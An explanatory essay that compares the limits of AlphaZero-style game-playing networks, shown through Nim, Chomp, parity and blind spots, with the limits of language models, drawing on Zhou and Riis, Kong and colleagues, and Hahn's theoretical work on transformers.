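# Do the limits of game-playing neural networks carry over to generative AI?

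## Game-playing networks, generative models and the argument that links them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on examples until the outputs are good enough to use. Game-playing networks choose moves in one game or a small set of games. The best known are AlphaGo and AlphaZero, from Google's laboratory DeepMind. Generative models also use neural networks, but to produce text, images or other data. The most widely used are large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

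Game-playing networks became superhuman, but people later found weaknesses in them. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts that AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on positions from human games, and that AlphaZero, at the end of 2017, used no human games. An amateur can beat some superhuman Go programs by steering them into one odd pattern, and AlphaZero's training method struggles with Nim, a matchstick game for children. Some researchers and writers suspect that language models have similar weaknesses because they are also deep networks. Others think that size, varied data or further training will fix them.

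### How an AlphaZero-style program works

The program's neural network takes the board as an array of numbers and produces two outputs. The policy network gives every legal move a probability, which is higher for moves that look promising. The value network gives a number between −1 and +1 that estimates who is winning. In most programs, the two networks share their early layers.

Neither output settles the move on its own. That is the job of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS, or simply tree search), a procedure that explores possible continuations before the program commits itself. It starts from the current position and walks down a tree of moves. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest score

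Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average value the search has found so far for positions reached through the move, P(s,a) is the policy network's probability for the move, N(s) and N(s,a) count the visits to the position and to the move, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as visits to that move increase. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, takes the value network's estimate of it, and updates the averages of all the moves that led there. After hundreds or thousands of walks, the program plays the move with the most visits.

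The search can correct a mediocre guess by the policy network. But it rarely visits a move that the network gives a probability near zero, so a winning move can go unexamined for a very long time. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, call positions where this happens "blind spots".

The networks get their weights from self-play, in which the program learns from games against copies of itself. It begins with the rules and random weights. Every position in every game then supplies two training targets: the share of search visits that each move received, π, and the final result of the game, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small (programs usually add a penalty on large weights):

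(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Training moves the value v towards the game's real result and the probabilities p towards the search's choices. The policy network therefore learns to imitate the search, which makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats. Ilya Sutskever, then research director of OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that self-play also forces constant improvement, because the opponent is always equally strong and immediately uses any small discovery against the player that made it.

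The self-play loop needs the rules before training starts, as Scientific American points out, and a program that has learned chess, Go and shogi this way cannot apply what it learned to a different game. The loop also needs a perfect simulator. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". If the value network's estimates are no better than chance, the search returns noise and the policy network learns to imitate it. Zhou and Riis diagnose this failure in Nim.

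### How a language model is made

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. A program cuts a huge body of text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token in it serves as the correct answer. Nearly all language models use the transformer, a network design built on attention. For each token, the network computes how much weight to give each earlier token and combines their information accordingly. The network has a fixed stack of layers that do this, and one pass through the stack produces one new token.

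A pretrained model is built to continue text, not to answer questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task, often with examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning. A person, another model or an automatic checker scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* notes that reinforcement learning also taught earlier programs to play Atari games.

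The model can also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass, so a calculation too long for one pass can continue over many. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained by reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of thought. Many reasoning models can also use tools, for instance by writing and running a short program.

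To play a game, a language model still needs someone to supply a harness, the software that shows the model the game, keeps its notes and carries out its moves.

### What the two have in common

Both kinds of network learn by gradient descent. For each weight, the computer works out which direction of change would reduce the error on a batch of examples, and takes a small step that way. Repeating this lowers the average error over the training data. Rare cases barely affect that average, so a network can have a very low training error and still get some of them wrong.

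Zhou and Riis distinguish between a "champion" and an "expert". A champion wins from the normal starting position, if necessary by steering every game into positions it knows. An expert finds the best move in any legal position. Self-play rewards champions, and would reward experts only if winning from the start required expertise everywhere, which in many games it doesn't. Something similar plausibly holds for text, where a model that continues ordinary prose and solves ordinary exercises is under little pressure to get unusual ones right.

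Game-playing networks and generative models differ less in design than they used to. The classic Go programs use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the board, but some newer chess networks are transformers.

### Where they part

Game-playing networks and language models differ most in their training data. A self-play program has an unlimited supply of games, but they are all of one kind and all played at its own strength. A language model is trained on a vast but finite collection of human writing, which includes the rules of most games, strategy books and mathematics. That collection may well include the solution of Nim, which Charles Bouton published in 1901, whereas AlphaZero had no text to learn from. But NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary of a paper by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues, says that language models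 do badly at unfamiliar games, probably because they are trained on text and not on sequences of game states and actions.

The training objectives also differ. AlphaZero learns only to maximise the result of the game. A language model first learns to predict text, including human mistakes, and later to score well on a mixture of tasks. This produces one model for many purposes, whereas the older method typically produces a separate instance for each game, as the forum post *What is the most impressive game LLMs can play well* observes. A user can describe a game to a language model and ask for a move.

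The two kinds of system also deliberate differently. AlphaZero uses a fixed algorithm, written by engineers, that only looks ahead move by move. It cannot count the matches, notice a pattern and write down a rule. A chain of thought can include any of these steps, although nothing guarantees that they are correct. This difference matters for Nim because Zhou and Riis suggest that a better game player would need "meta-actions", such as working out a sum on paper or calling a separate solver. They proposed these as an extension of AlphaZero, but a reasoning model with a code tool already has something close to both.

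Hybrid systems further blur the distinction between game-playing networks and generative models. SIMA 2, a DeepMind system for three-dimensional video games, combines an existing game-playing agent with the Gemini language model, according to Popular Science. A failure in such a system might come from either component.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put as strongly as its materials allow, the argument from games to generative models runs like this:

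1. Game-playing networks of superhuman strength fail on cases that a beginner would handle.
2. These failures come from the networks and from the way training shapes them, not from an accident of one game or one program.
3. Language models are deep networks too, and get their weights in the same way, from examples and rewards.
4. What language models have in addition (size, varied text, fine-tuning, written reasoning, tools) does not remove the cause.
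5. Therefore language models have the same limits.

None of the writers below asserts the whole of it.

Zhou and Riis give the most definite version of the claim about causes. It concerns the parity function, which is determined by whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd or even. The string 1011 has three ones, so its parity is odd. Changing any single bit flips the parity. If any single bit is hidden, the rest give no information about the parity, whereas a player can still tell a good deal about who is ahead from a Go board with one corner covered. A method that learns by finding partial correlations between input and outcome therefore finds none in parity.

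In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Parity matters because the winning player depends on the nim-sum, which is the result of writing the heap sizes in binary and adding them without carrying. Each digit of the nim-sum is the parity of the number of ones in that column. Heaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 01, 10 and 11 in binary. Both columns hold two ones, so the nim-sum is zero and the player to move loses against perfect play. Heaps of 1, 2 and 4 have a nonzero nim-sum, 111, and the player to move wins by taking one counter from the heap of four.

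Zhou and Riis argue that such a function is inherently hard for generic neural networks, including transformers, to learn implicitly, and that this is more of a bottleneck than self-play itself. Their own Nim program, however, uses an LSTM, an older design that reads its input one element at a time. For transformers, they rely on a theoretical analysis by Michael Hahn (2020), which suggests that transformers fail on parity once the input is long enough. They also say they are not trying to prove that AlphaZero-style methods can never master Nim. Riis's public summary, in a notice from Queen Mary University of London, is broader but still careful: "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle." This applies to language models as a reason to look for further evidence, but it doesn't predict what that evidence will show.

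In Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026), the science journalist John Timmer presents the failures as a way to find blind spots that may become critical as people rely on AI for more kinds of problem, and he extends the concern to mathematics. The extension is natural, since the nim-sum is arithmetic. It still needs the premise about additions as much as the rest of the argument does, because a network that must infer the arithmetic from wins and losses is in a different position from one trained on a textbook that explains it.

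Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy against KataGo, a strong open-source Go program. An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to make one particular program fail, rather than to play well in general. The researchers conclude that capability is distinct from robustness, since even a superhuman system can perform far worse in the worst case than on average. They note that language systems are also vulnerable to inputs designed to mislead them, and they urge caution wherever an attacker has something to gain. Their claim is that the systems share a general kind of vulnerability, not that language models have KataGo's particular flaw.

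Togelius and colleagues are often read as making the same argument, and I think wrongly placed.

They argue that each method fails at unfamiliar games for a different reason. According to NYU Tandon's summary, reinforcement learning overfits to the scenarios it trained on, planning needs a fast and accurate simulator that most video games cannot provide, and language models lack both experience of play and a way to accumulate knowledge over a long session. They say that when a language model faces a game it has not seen, "the result is almost certain failure", as quoted in Popular Science. They consider programming an exception that is consistent with their argument. It is a "game" with clear goals and instant feedback, and models have mastered it because they trained on so much of it.

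The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about additions, which has the least support. Zhou and Riis do not test it, Wang and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that capability alone is enough, and Togelius and colleagues defend a similar premise, but only for unfamiliar games.

### Three replies

Those who reject the conclusion mostly attack that premise, and they do so in three ways.

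One reply is that scale reduces these limits. The novelist Robin Sloan, quoted in Willison (2026), places AlphaGo in a long line of systems that people trained for a particular purpose, and holds that with language models "the mechanism & scale of that training did something new". Sloan is writing about generality, and a general system could still be brittle in many places, so the reply must also claim that scale reduces brittleness. It then predicts that within a family of models built the same way, the failure shrinks as the models grow, even if nobody tries to fix it. Hahn's analysis suggests a complication. If a transformer of any given size fails on parity at some input length, a larger one may only fail at a longer length. A test at one fixed length would then suggest that scale had fixed the failure when it had only moved it to longer inputs.

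Another reply is that a network with varied training should hold up on a changed or new game where a network with narrow training collapses. In *Research Statement*, Sam Earle, a researcher at New York University, describes a programme in which games and players evolve together, the games becoming harder as the players become "more general and robust". An earlier example is IMPALA, a 2018 DeepMind system that learned 57 Atari games and 30 three-dimensional levels and, Quanta Magazine reported, seemed to carry knowledge from one task to another. Earle's position gives defenders of language models only limited support, however. He doubts that massive amounts of static data will suffice for generally capable AI and wants the variety to come from interactive environments, so the internet may not offer the kind of diversity he thinks is needed.

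The last reply is that fine-tuning a network on a failure removes it. David Wu, the lead developer of KataGo, has acted on this view, if not stated it outright, by giving the program extra training against the pattern that beat it. Success on the old failures is not enough to support the reply, because a network could memorise them. If the reply is right, close variants should stop working too, and a determined opponent who starts afresh should find nothing comparable. If similar new failures appear after each repair, the training has only moved the weakness.

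### What "carry over" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity about what it means for a limit to carry over. People who say that one does may mean that generative models show the same outward failure, that they fail from the same cause, or that the failure resists repair in the same way. One of these claims can easily be true without the others.

A language model can fail in the same way as a game-playing network for a different reason. If it miscounts the ones in a long string, the failure resembles that of a network that cannot evaluate Nim, but the cause may be that its tokens combine several digits or that it copied the string incorrectly. Neither has anything to do with learning parity from the results of games. A language model can also share the network's limitation without failing. A transformer might be unable to compute the parity of a long string in one pass, as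 the theory suggests, and still answer correctly every time because it works through the bits in writing or runs code.

How hard a weakness is to fix probably matters most to people who use these systems. A weakness is only a nuisance if a week of fine-tuning or one more sentence in the prompt removes it, but if it returns in a new form after every repair, that is a reason not to use the system for some jobs at all. A language model and AlphaZero may share a failure, and even its cause, but differ in how easily it can be fixed, because a language model can be given a written rule and AlphaZero cannot.

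The sources address different meanings. Zhou and Riis make a claim about cause. Togelius and colleagues describe failures that look alike but have separate causes. Wang and colleagues draw a lesson partly about repair, since they doubt that such vulnerabilities disappear as systems improve.

### What a deciding test needs

A test needs either a known correct answer or a human baseline to distinguish wrong answers from merely strange ones. In Nim, the correct move is known for every position, so researchers can measure play across the whole game instead of counting wins, according to Queen Mary University of London's notice. Most video games have no such solution, so a system must be compared with people who get the same game and the same time to learn it. Popular Science reports that Togelius and colleagues propose a demanding version of this test, in which a system must play and win the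 top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, with no previous training on any of them, in about the time a human would need.

*Reason to Play* (Csaba, Mattar and Tomov, 2026) compares reasoning models with deep reinforcement-learning agents, using recordings of people learning unfamiliar video games in a brain scanner. Both kinds of system play the same games as the people did, and are compared on how well they play, how closely their learning resembles human learning, and how well they predict the brain activity. The design suits the question unusually well because studies rarely test both kinds of system on the same task with the same measures.

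The test material must also be absent from the training data. This is easy to check for AlphaZero, whose training games researchers can log, but much harder for a language model trained on much of the internet. Such a model may find a correct move in Nim by calculating it or only by recalling a famous trick. One remedy is to obfuscate a known game by changing its names, symbols or story while keeping its structure. If performance drops, the model was relying on those familiar details. Another is to keep supplying new games, as *GVGAI-LLM* (2025) and *AI GameStore* (2026) do, because any fixed set eventually ends up in somebody's training data.

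Finally, the experimenter must state the harness, which involves many decisions. The forum post *LLMs Suck at Deep Thinking Part 3* describes a plan for matches between language models and people. On every turn, the model receives the rules, the past board states, a list of legal moves and an encouragement to think deeply. More than 20 illegal attempts in a row forfeit the match. Models have under ten minutes to respond, and humans have under five to choose a move. Each choice changes what a loss would mean. Illegal moves are hard to blame on ignorance of the rules if the model has a list of legal ones, and a model that isn't shown the past boards might lose through poor memory rather than poor judgement. A code tool would change more than any of these, because the model would only need to recognise Nim and could leave the calculation to a program. The number of search steps per move plays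 a comparable part for game-playing networks.

Even a test with all of this shows only whether a failure occurs. To find the cause, researchers have to change one component and keep the others fixed. Zhou and Riis do this by replacing the neural networks in their Nim program with lookup tables and leaving the rest of the training unchanged. A similar experiment on a language model might prevent it from using a chain of thought, or vary its training data while keeping its size fixed, though outside researchers can rarely do the latter with a commercial model.

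## Nim: a simple rule that self-play does not find

Nim is a good first example because anyone can check every move by hand. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in any position. Chess is partisan because only one player may move the white pieces.

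### How to win

The nim-sum decides who wins. Take a board with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters and write the heap sizes in binary:

| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A column gets a 1 in the bottom row if it holds an odd number of ones. The bottom row is the nim-sum, here 1001, which is nine in binary. The player to move wants to leave a nim-sum of zero. Taking the whole heap of nine does this, and it is the only winning first move.

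A player can look for a winning move on any board by adding the nim-sum to each heap in turn, again without carrying. If the result is smaller than the heap, reducing the heap to that number wins. With a nim-sum of nine, the heap of nine gives zero, so removing the whole heap wins. Players can't add counters, so the heap of seven, which gives 14, has no winning move.

The method works because every move changes at least one binary digit of one heap, and so changes the nim-sum. Any move from a nim-sum of zero therefore makes it nonzero, and from a nonzero nim-sum there is always a move that restores zero. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

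Suppose that no heap holds more than seven counters and that somebody covers one heap. The player to move is losing only if the covered heap equals the nim-sum of the visible ones. If all eight sizes from zero to seven are equally likely, the chance of that is one in eight, whatever the visible heaps are. The visible heaps therefore give no information about who is ahead, whereas a partly covered chess or Go board usually gives some.

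### What Zhou and Riis built

For a study published in the journal Machine Learning in 2026, Zhou and Riis wrote their own AlphaZero-style program. Its policy and value networks share one LSTM layer with 128 hidden units. Adding more layers made training unstable. They chose an LSTM because in theory it can compute parity exactly. The input shows each counter as a 1 and each removed counter as a 0, with −1 between heaps, so the network has to count the counters in a heap before it can use the binary digits of the heap's size.

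They trained the program on boards of five, six and seven heaps, with starting sizes of 1, 3, 5 and so on. They measured its playing strength with an Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, using matches against its own earlier versions. They also compared both networks' outputs with the correct answers from the nim-sum. The last row of the table below is a count of positions and does not come from their paper.

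| | 5 heaps | 6 heaps | 7 heaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible positions | 3,840 | 46,080 | 645,120 |
| Legal first moves | 25 | 36 | 49 |
| Search simulations per move | 50 | 60 | 100 |
| Accuracy of the value network | about 90% | above 60% | about 50% |
| Accuracy of always answering "won" | 90% | 92.5% | about 94% |

On five heaps, the move the policy network rated highest was correct much more often than a random move. On seven heaps, it was correct about as often as a random move. The Elo rating rose quickly on five heaps, slowly on six, and hardly at all on seven after about 420 rounds of training. The training error still fell on all three boards, because the networks were getting better at predicting their own games without learning the rule behind them.

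The value network's scores are hard to interpret because most positions are won for the player to move. Only positions with a nim-sum of zero are lost, and on five heaps these make up 384 of the 3,840 positions. A network that predicted a win for every position would therefore score 90%, the same as the trained network. The trained network learned more than that, since it correctly judged the position after the best opening move to be lost for the opponent, but the 90% score doesn't show how much more. On six and seven heaps, Zhou and Riis tested 10,000 randomly sampled positions and interpreted a score near 50% as guessing. If they sampled all positions with equal probability, the seven-heap network did far worse than it would have by always predicting a win. The policy scores are better evidence because they come with a random player's scores for comparison.

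### Four million simulations and the wrong move

Individual positions show how the search and the networks fail together. In the opening position 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9% to the correct move, taking the whole heap of nine. Zhou and Riis then tried 1, 3, 5, 5, 9, which is the same position with two counters removed from the heap of seven.

The two fives cancel, 1 and 3 make 2, and 2 with 9 makes 11. Adding 11 shrinks only the heap of nine, which becomes 2, so the only winning move is to take seven counters from that heap. The policy network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. That leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1. The opponent can then win by removing the heap of three, which leaves two equal pairs, and copying each move in the matching heap.

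More search did not help. Taking seven received one visit after 64 simulations (1.56% of visits), one after 65,536 (0.0015%) and about nine after 4,194,304 (0.00021%).

Zhou and Riis blame the policy network's overconfidence, which certainly helped steer the search away from the winning move. But the visit counts suggest that the value network failed as well. The program needs only one visit to a move to get an estimate of the resulting position. The value network had already rated taking eight as almost certainly lost (−0.99), and the best of the other moves listed in the paper had only an estimated 12.5% chance of winning. If the value network had rated taking seven as a win, the search would have returned to that move at once.

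The search can recover from the policy network's mistakes when the network gives its top move a lower probability. With heaps of 1, 3, 3, 5, 4 and 10, the only winning move is to take all ten, and the network's four highest-ranked moves all lose. But its top move had a probability of only 47.4%. The winning move had three visits after 1,024 simulations, more than half of all visits after 65,536, and 99.1% after four million.

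On the seven-heap opening, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly across the moves and the value network rated every move near zero, so the search had no wrong preference to overcome. The nim-sum of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 13 is 15, and three moves win: taking three from the heap of nine, seven from the eleven, or eleven from the thirteen. (The paper lists taking seven from the nine instead of three, which is a mistake because it leaves a nim-sum of 4.) After four million simulations, the two winning moves that the paper lists correctly had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than the roughly 2% that each would have had if the visits were split evenly between the 49 moves.

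### Champions, experts and a chess program

Because of these positions, Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, who wins from the normal start, from an expert, who finds the best move in any position. Their extreme example has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. Every later move must remove a single counter, and the other player runs out of moves first. A champion on this board needs to remember only that first move, while an expert must handle any position that still has the heap of two, where the right move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

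The five-heap program looks much more like a champion than an expert. It plays the right opening, and the position it gets badly wrong can only arise after the first player makes a mistake, so a program that opens correctly seldom trains on it. The seven-heap program is neither a champion nor an expert. The Elo rating is also a weak test of a champion, because a champion should beat every opponent and the rating only measures progress against the program's earlier versions.

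Zhou and Riis tested whether a much larger and better-trained program would have the same trouble. They used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, in a version with a larger network than AlphaZero's. They gave it a chess position built so that the pawn moves imitate a small game of Nim. The policy network assigned a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. The value network correctly judged the second move to be winning, with a 90.3% chance of victory, and the search switched to it after examining three positions.

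Another position came from a real game against the engine Stockfish, in which Leela had missed a forced checkmate in five moves. Leela still did not find the mate after searching more than a million positions, although a conventional engine would normally find it almost instantly. This is a real blind spot, but it is poor evidence about parity, because the paper does not show that odd and even counts play any part in the position. The policy network ranked the winning first move second, with 16.5%, so the difficulty must lie later in the sequence. The chess examples show that a strong program can miss a win and that its first guess can be wrong in a Nim-like position, but search immediately corrected the error in the one clear case of parity.

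### Two controls

The collapse on larger boards could come from the neural networks or from the self-play used to train them. Zhou and Riis ran two experiments with five heaps to test these two explanations separately.

In the first, they replaced only the networks, using lookup tables with a separate entry for every position. A table cannot generalise from one position to another, but it can store any rule exactly. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their policy was right about twice as often as the policy network's. There was little difference in the value estimates. So self-play on this board does generate targets from which the right moves can be learned, but the network failed to learn many of those moves.

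This is good evidence about five heaps but much weaker evidence about seven. The paper's figures suggest that training on five heaps covered about 500,000 positions, counting repeats, or an average of about 130 for each possible position. The same amount of training on seven heaps gives little more than one per position. A lookup table would presumably fail there too, because it would have too little data on each position. The decline from five to seven heaps therefore reflects both a harder parity problem and thinner coverage, and the control cannot separate their effects.

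The second experiment used a partisan version of Nim, in which one player may take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9 and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. A player whose heaps are empty loses. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time so that the supply lasts, and it does not depend on parity. The same program learned this within ten rounds of training. In a position where each side had eight counters left, the policy network assigned 93% of its probability to single-counter moves for one player and at least 83% for the other.

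Zhou and Riis treat the contrast as support for their central claim. It rules out a simple bug and shows that the network can read the board encoding well enough to play. But the partisan game is very easy. A player can follow "take one" without looking at the heap sizes, so the change removed parity and almost every other difficulty. A partisan game that is hard to play well would have made a fairer comparison.

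The small scale of the experiments is another reason for caution. A layer of 128 units is tiny by current standards, and 100 simulations for 49 possible moves is about two per move. The paper also lists several approaches it did not test, including networks that ignore the order of the heaps and newer versions of AlphaZero with better exploration. The results show that one small program, trained in the standard way, doesn't find the rule, and that on the smallest board its network is a large part of the reason.

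### Giving the network the previous position

In *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, Riis (2024) asks what would have to change for a simple network to play Nim well. He first proves that some networks cannot. His proof uses a board with one heap of two and many other heaps that are either empty or hold a single counter. The only winning move is to reduce the heap of two to 1 if the number of single counters is odd, and to 0 if it is even. Any network that always finds this move has therefore computed the parity of that number.

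Riis then considers networks with a fixed number of layers, a size that does not grow too quickly with the board, and weights within a fixed range, so that a fixed number of inputs is always enough to switch a unit on. He shows that such a network can be rewritten as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers. Mathematicians proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute the parity of arbitrarily long inputs.

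As Riis says, the proof does not cover the networks that people normally train, because their weights and thresholds are not restricted in this way. It doesn't cover the LSTM either, because an LSTM takes one step for each element of its input and its calculation therefore gets longer as the board grows. Riis shows that a network of this general type can keep a running nim-sum and update it after every heap. The LSTM could in principle have represented the rule, but training did not find it, so the earlier paper's phrase "representational bottleneck" is too strong for its own experiment.

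His best-known remedy is to show the network two frames, the current position and the one before it. Suppose a player has just left heaps of 3, 5 and 6, whose nim-sum is zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. In binary, 5 and 4 differ only in the last digit, so the player needs a reply that flips the last digit of the nim-sum back. Reducing the 3 to 2 does this, leaving heaps of 2, 4 and 6 with a nim-sum of zero. The player can find this reply by seeing how one heap changed and looking for a move that matches, without computing the nim-sum of the whole board.

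To test this, Riis trained networks on a million examples from a 20-heap game, each labelled with a correct reply. The network that saw two frames learned to return the nim-sum to zero. The one that saw only the current position did badly, and stayed near chance according to *NIM*, an online demonstration of the work from Queen Mary University of London.

The extra frame makes winning replies learnable on a far larger board than the seven heaps on which the self-play program failed. But the network has learned a way to avoid computing the nim-sum, and this method works only if the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so somebody else has to find the first winning move. Riis gives the example of a single heap of two. A program that has no earlier frame and simply takes one counter leaves the last one to its opponent and loses a game it could have won in one move. The experiment also gave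 the network the correct replies, and Riis leaves open whether a network would learn this method through self-play.

Another of Riis's methods uses only the current position, not the history of moves. A simple policy plays both sides to the end of the game, always taking one counter. The number of moves then equals the number of counters on the board, so the winner of this simulated game shows whether that number is odd or even, which is the last binary digit of the nim-sum. Other simple policies reveal the other digits. Riis reports that, with several policies trained to imitate these rules, the method classifies positions as won or lost perfectly. The parity comes from the long sequence of moves, so a program can use many small steps to compute what a shallow network cannot compute in one.

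### Chomp and Connect Four

Nim is only one game, and its rule is unusually arithmetical. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) examines the same question in Chomp, another impartial game. Players take turns removing squares from a rectangular grid whose top-left corner is poisoned. Each move removes a chosen square and everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the poisoned corner loses.

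Chomp has a counterpart to the nim-sum, the Grundy number. The Grundy number of a position is the smallest whole number, counting from zero, that is not the Grundy number of any position reachable in one move. A position with the number zero is lost for the player to move, so the winning strategy is to always leave the opponent in such a position. In Nim, the Grundy number is the nim-sum. Chomp has no such shortcut on most boards, so Kong and colleagues computed the numbers with an exact solver and compared the program's moves with the results.

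In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the AlphaZero-style program played every winning turn correctly. The paper treats this as a check that the program works. The task is also rather easy, because the recorded opening move removes everything except the top row and the left column, which leaves two arms of equal length. After that, the program only copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm.

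This trick is not available on 9×10 and 10×11 boards. In 60 games on each, the program never found a winning first move. Its moves agreed with the solver's 61% of the time on the smaller board and 47% on the larger. Showing the network the last three positions did not help, with agreement at 48% and 46%. Kong and colleagues point out that this does not contradict Riis, because a move in Nim changes one heap by a visible amount, whereas a move in Chomp cuts away a whole region and has no simple matching reply.

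Training with the solver did help. The researchers kept the network, the search and the self-play, and added a term to the training error that rewards the policy network for preferring the solver's moves. On 10×11, the program then played all 60 games perfectly. On 9×10, it played 34 of 60 perfectly and agreed with the solver on 95% of moves. The 10×11 program was a champion but not an expert, because it was right in only 29 of 35 positions reached by random moves.

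They ran the same comparison on Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. It is a partisan game and hard to play perfectly. Without the solver, the program chose a best move 79% of the time in full games and 59% of the time in random positions, and it made at least one mistake in each of its 60 games. With the solver's help, it chose a best move 85% and 77% of the time, but still never played a perfect game. Self-play can evidently fall short of perfect play even without parity of the Nim kind, which further weakens the lesson from the easy partisan Nim.

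Training was short, with 10 rounds for Chomp and 20 for Connect Four. Each round had 700 games, and every experiment had three repetitions. Some of the mistakes might disappear with more training. The finding about the repair is more reliable, because both versions of the program trained for the same number of rounds.

It also suggests a different cause from the lookup-table result. Zhou and Riis got better moves by replacing the network with a lookup table and keeping self-play, while Kong and colleagues got them by keeping the network and improving the training signal. Both results would fit if wrong labels harm a network more than a lookup table. Self-play labels a position with the result of the game, so a winning position is marked as lost if the player makes a losing mistake later. A lookup table averages out such errors over many visits to the same position. A network has to generalise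 from neighbouring positions, which in a game like Nim don't indicate who is winning. Zhou and Riis report from earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels leaves a network no better than chance at computing the parity of moderately long strings.

The direct evidence for this explanation is mixed. When Kong and colleagues checked the games of their finished Chomp programs, the plain version had won only 3 to 4% of the positions that were lost according to the solver. On the 9×10 board, the solver-trained version had won 14% of such positions, although it played much better. These counts don't cover the early rounds of training, when wrong labels should be most common. Training the original LSTM on seven-heap Nim with correct labels, which Zhou and Riis did not do, would be a more telling experiment. If the LSTM still failed to learn the rule, the fault would lie in the network;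 otherwise, it would lie in the training data from self-play.

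## Nim and parity in language models

Zhou and Riis tested an LSTM, so applying their result to language models depends on Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019, journal version 2020). Hahn asked what a transformer can compute in a single pass, without a chain of thought, as its input gets longer.

### Why one bit gets lost

The weights that a layer's attention gives to the tokens add up to one, so the layer passes on a weighted average. If the layer spreads its attention evenly over a string of bits, this average is the share of ones. Changing one bit always flips the parity, but it moves the share by 0.1 in a string of ten bits and by only 0.001 in a string of 1,000. In the longer string, the rest of the network must output "even" for 500 ones, "odd" for 501 and "even" for 502, although the three averages are almost identical.

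Hahn proves that uneven attention doesn't solve the problem. In a network with fixed weights, attention scores have some maximum size A, so in a string of length n no token can receive more than exp(2A)/(n − 1) of the attention. With a fixed number of layers, changing one bit therefore changes the final activation by at most a constant divided by n. If the output depends smoothly on that activation, the network gives nearly the same probabilities before and after the change, even though changing one bit flips the parity. As strings get longer, the network's cross-entropy, the error measure that language models train on, approaches that of random guessing.

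He gets a stronger result for hard attention, an idealised version where each attention head looks only at the token with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the bits in the right way is enough to draw every head's attention to those bits. However long the string is, the output then depends on only a limited number of the unfixed bits. Changing any of the other unfixed bits flips the parity but doesn't change the model's answer.

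Neither proof explains the Nim experiment because, as Hahn points out, an LSTM can track parity over an input of any length by storing the parity so far and flipping it at each 1. If language models had trouble with Nim for Hahn's reason, their failure would resemble that of Zhou and Riis's program but have a different cause.

For ordinary attention, Hahn's theorem also limits confidence rather than accuracy. A network that always gave the correct answer a probability of 50.001% would never make a mistake, but its cross-entropy would be close to that of guessing. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) constructed a transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. They brought its cross-entropy arbitrarily close to zero with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales activations and can enlarge a tiny difference. Hahn notes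 that for any maximum input length there is a transformer that makes no errors, although it may need more layers, more heads or larger weights as the maximum rises. So suitable weights exist, but whether training finds them is an open question.

### Writing the parity down

A language model doesn't have to answer in a single pass. It can write the parity so far after each bit, as in the second row of this table:

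| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity so far | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Parity so far if the second bit were 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each entry in the written chain depends only on the previous entry and the current bit. Changing the second bit flips every later entry, so its effect doesn't fade as the string gets longer. The chain serves the same purpose as a recurrent network's memory. A nim-sum can be computed the same way. For heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, the running nim-sum is 1, then 2, then 7, then 0.

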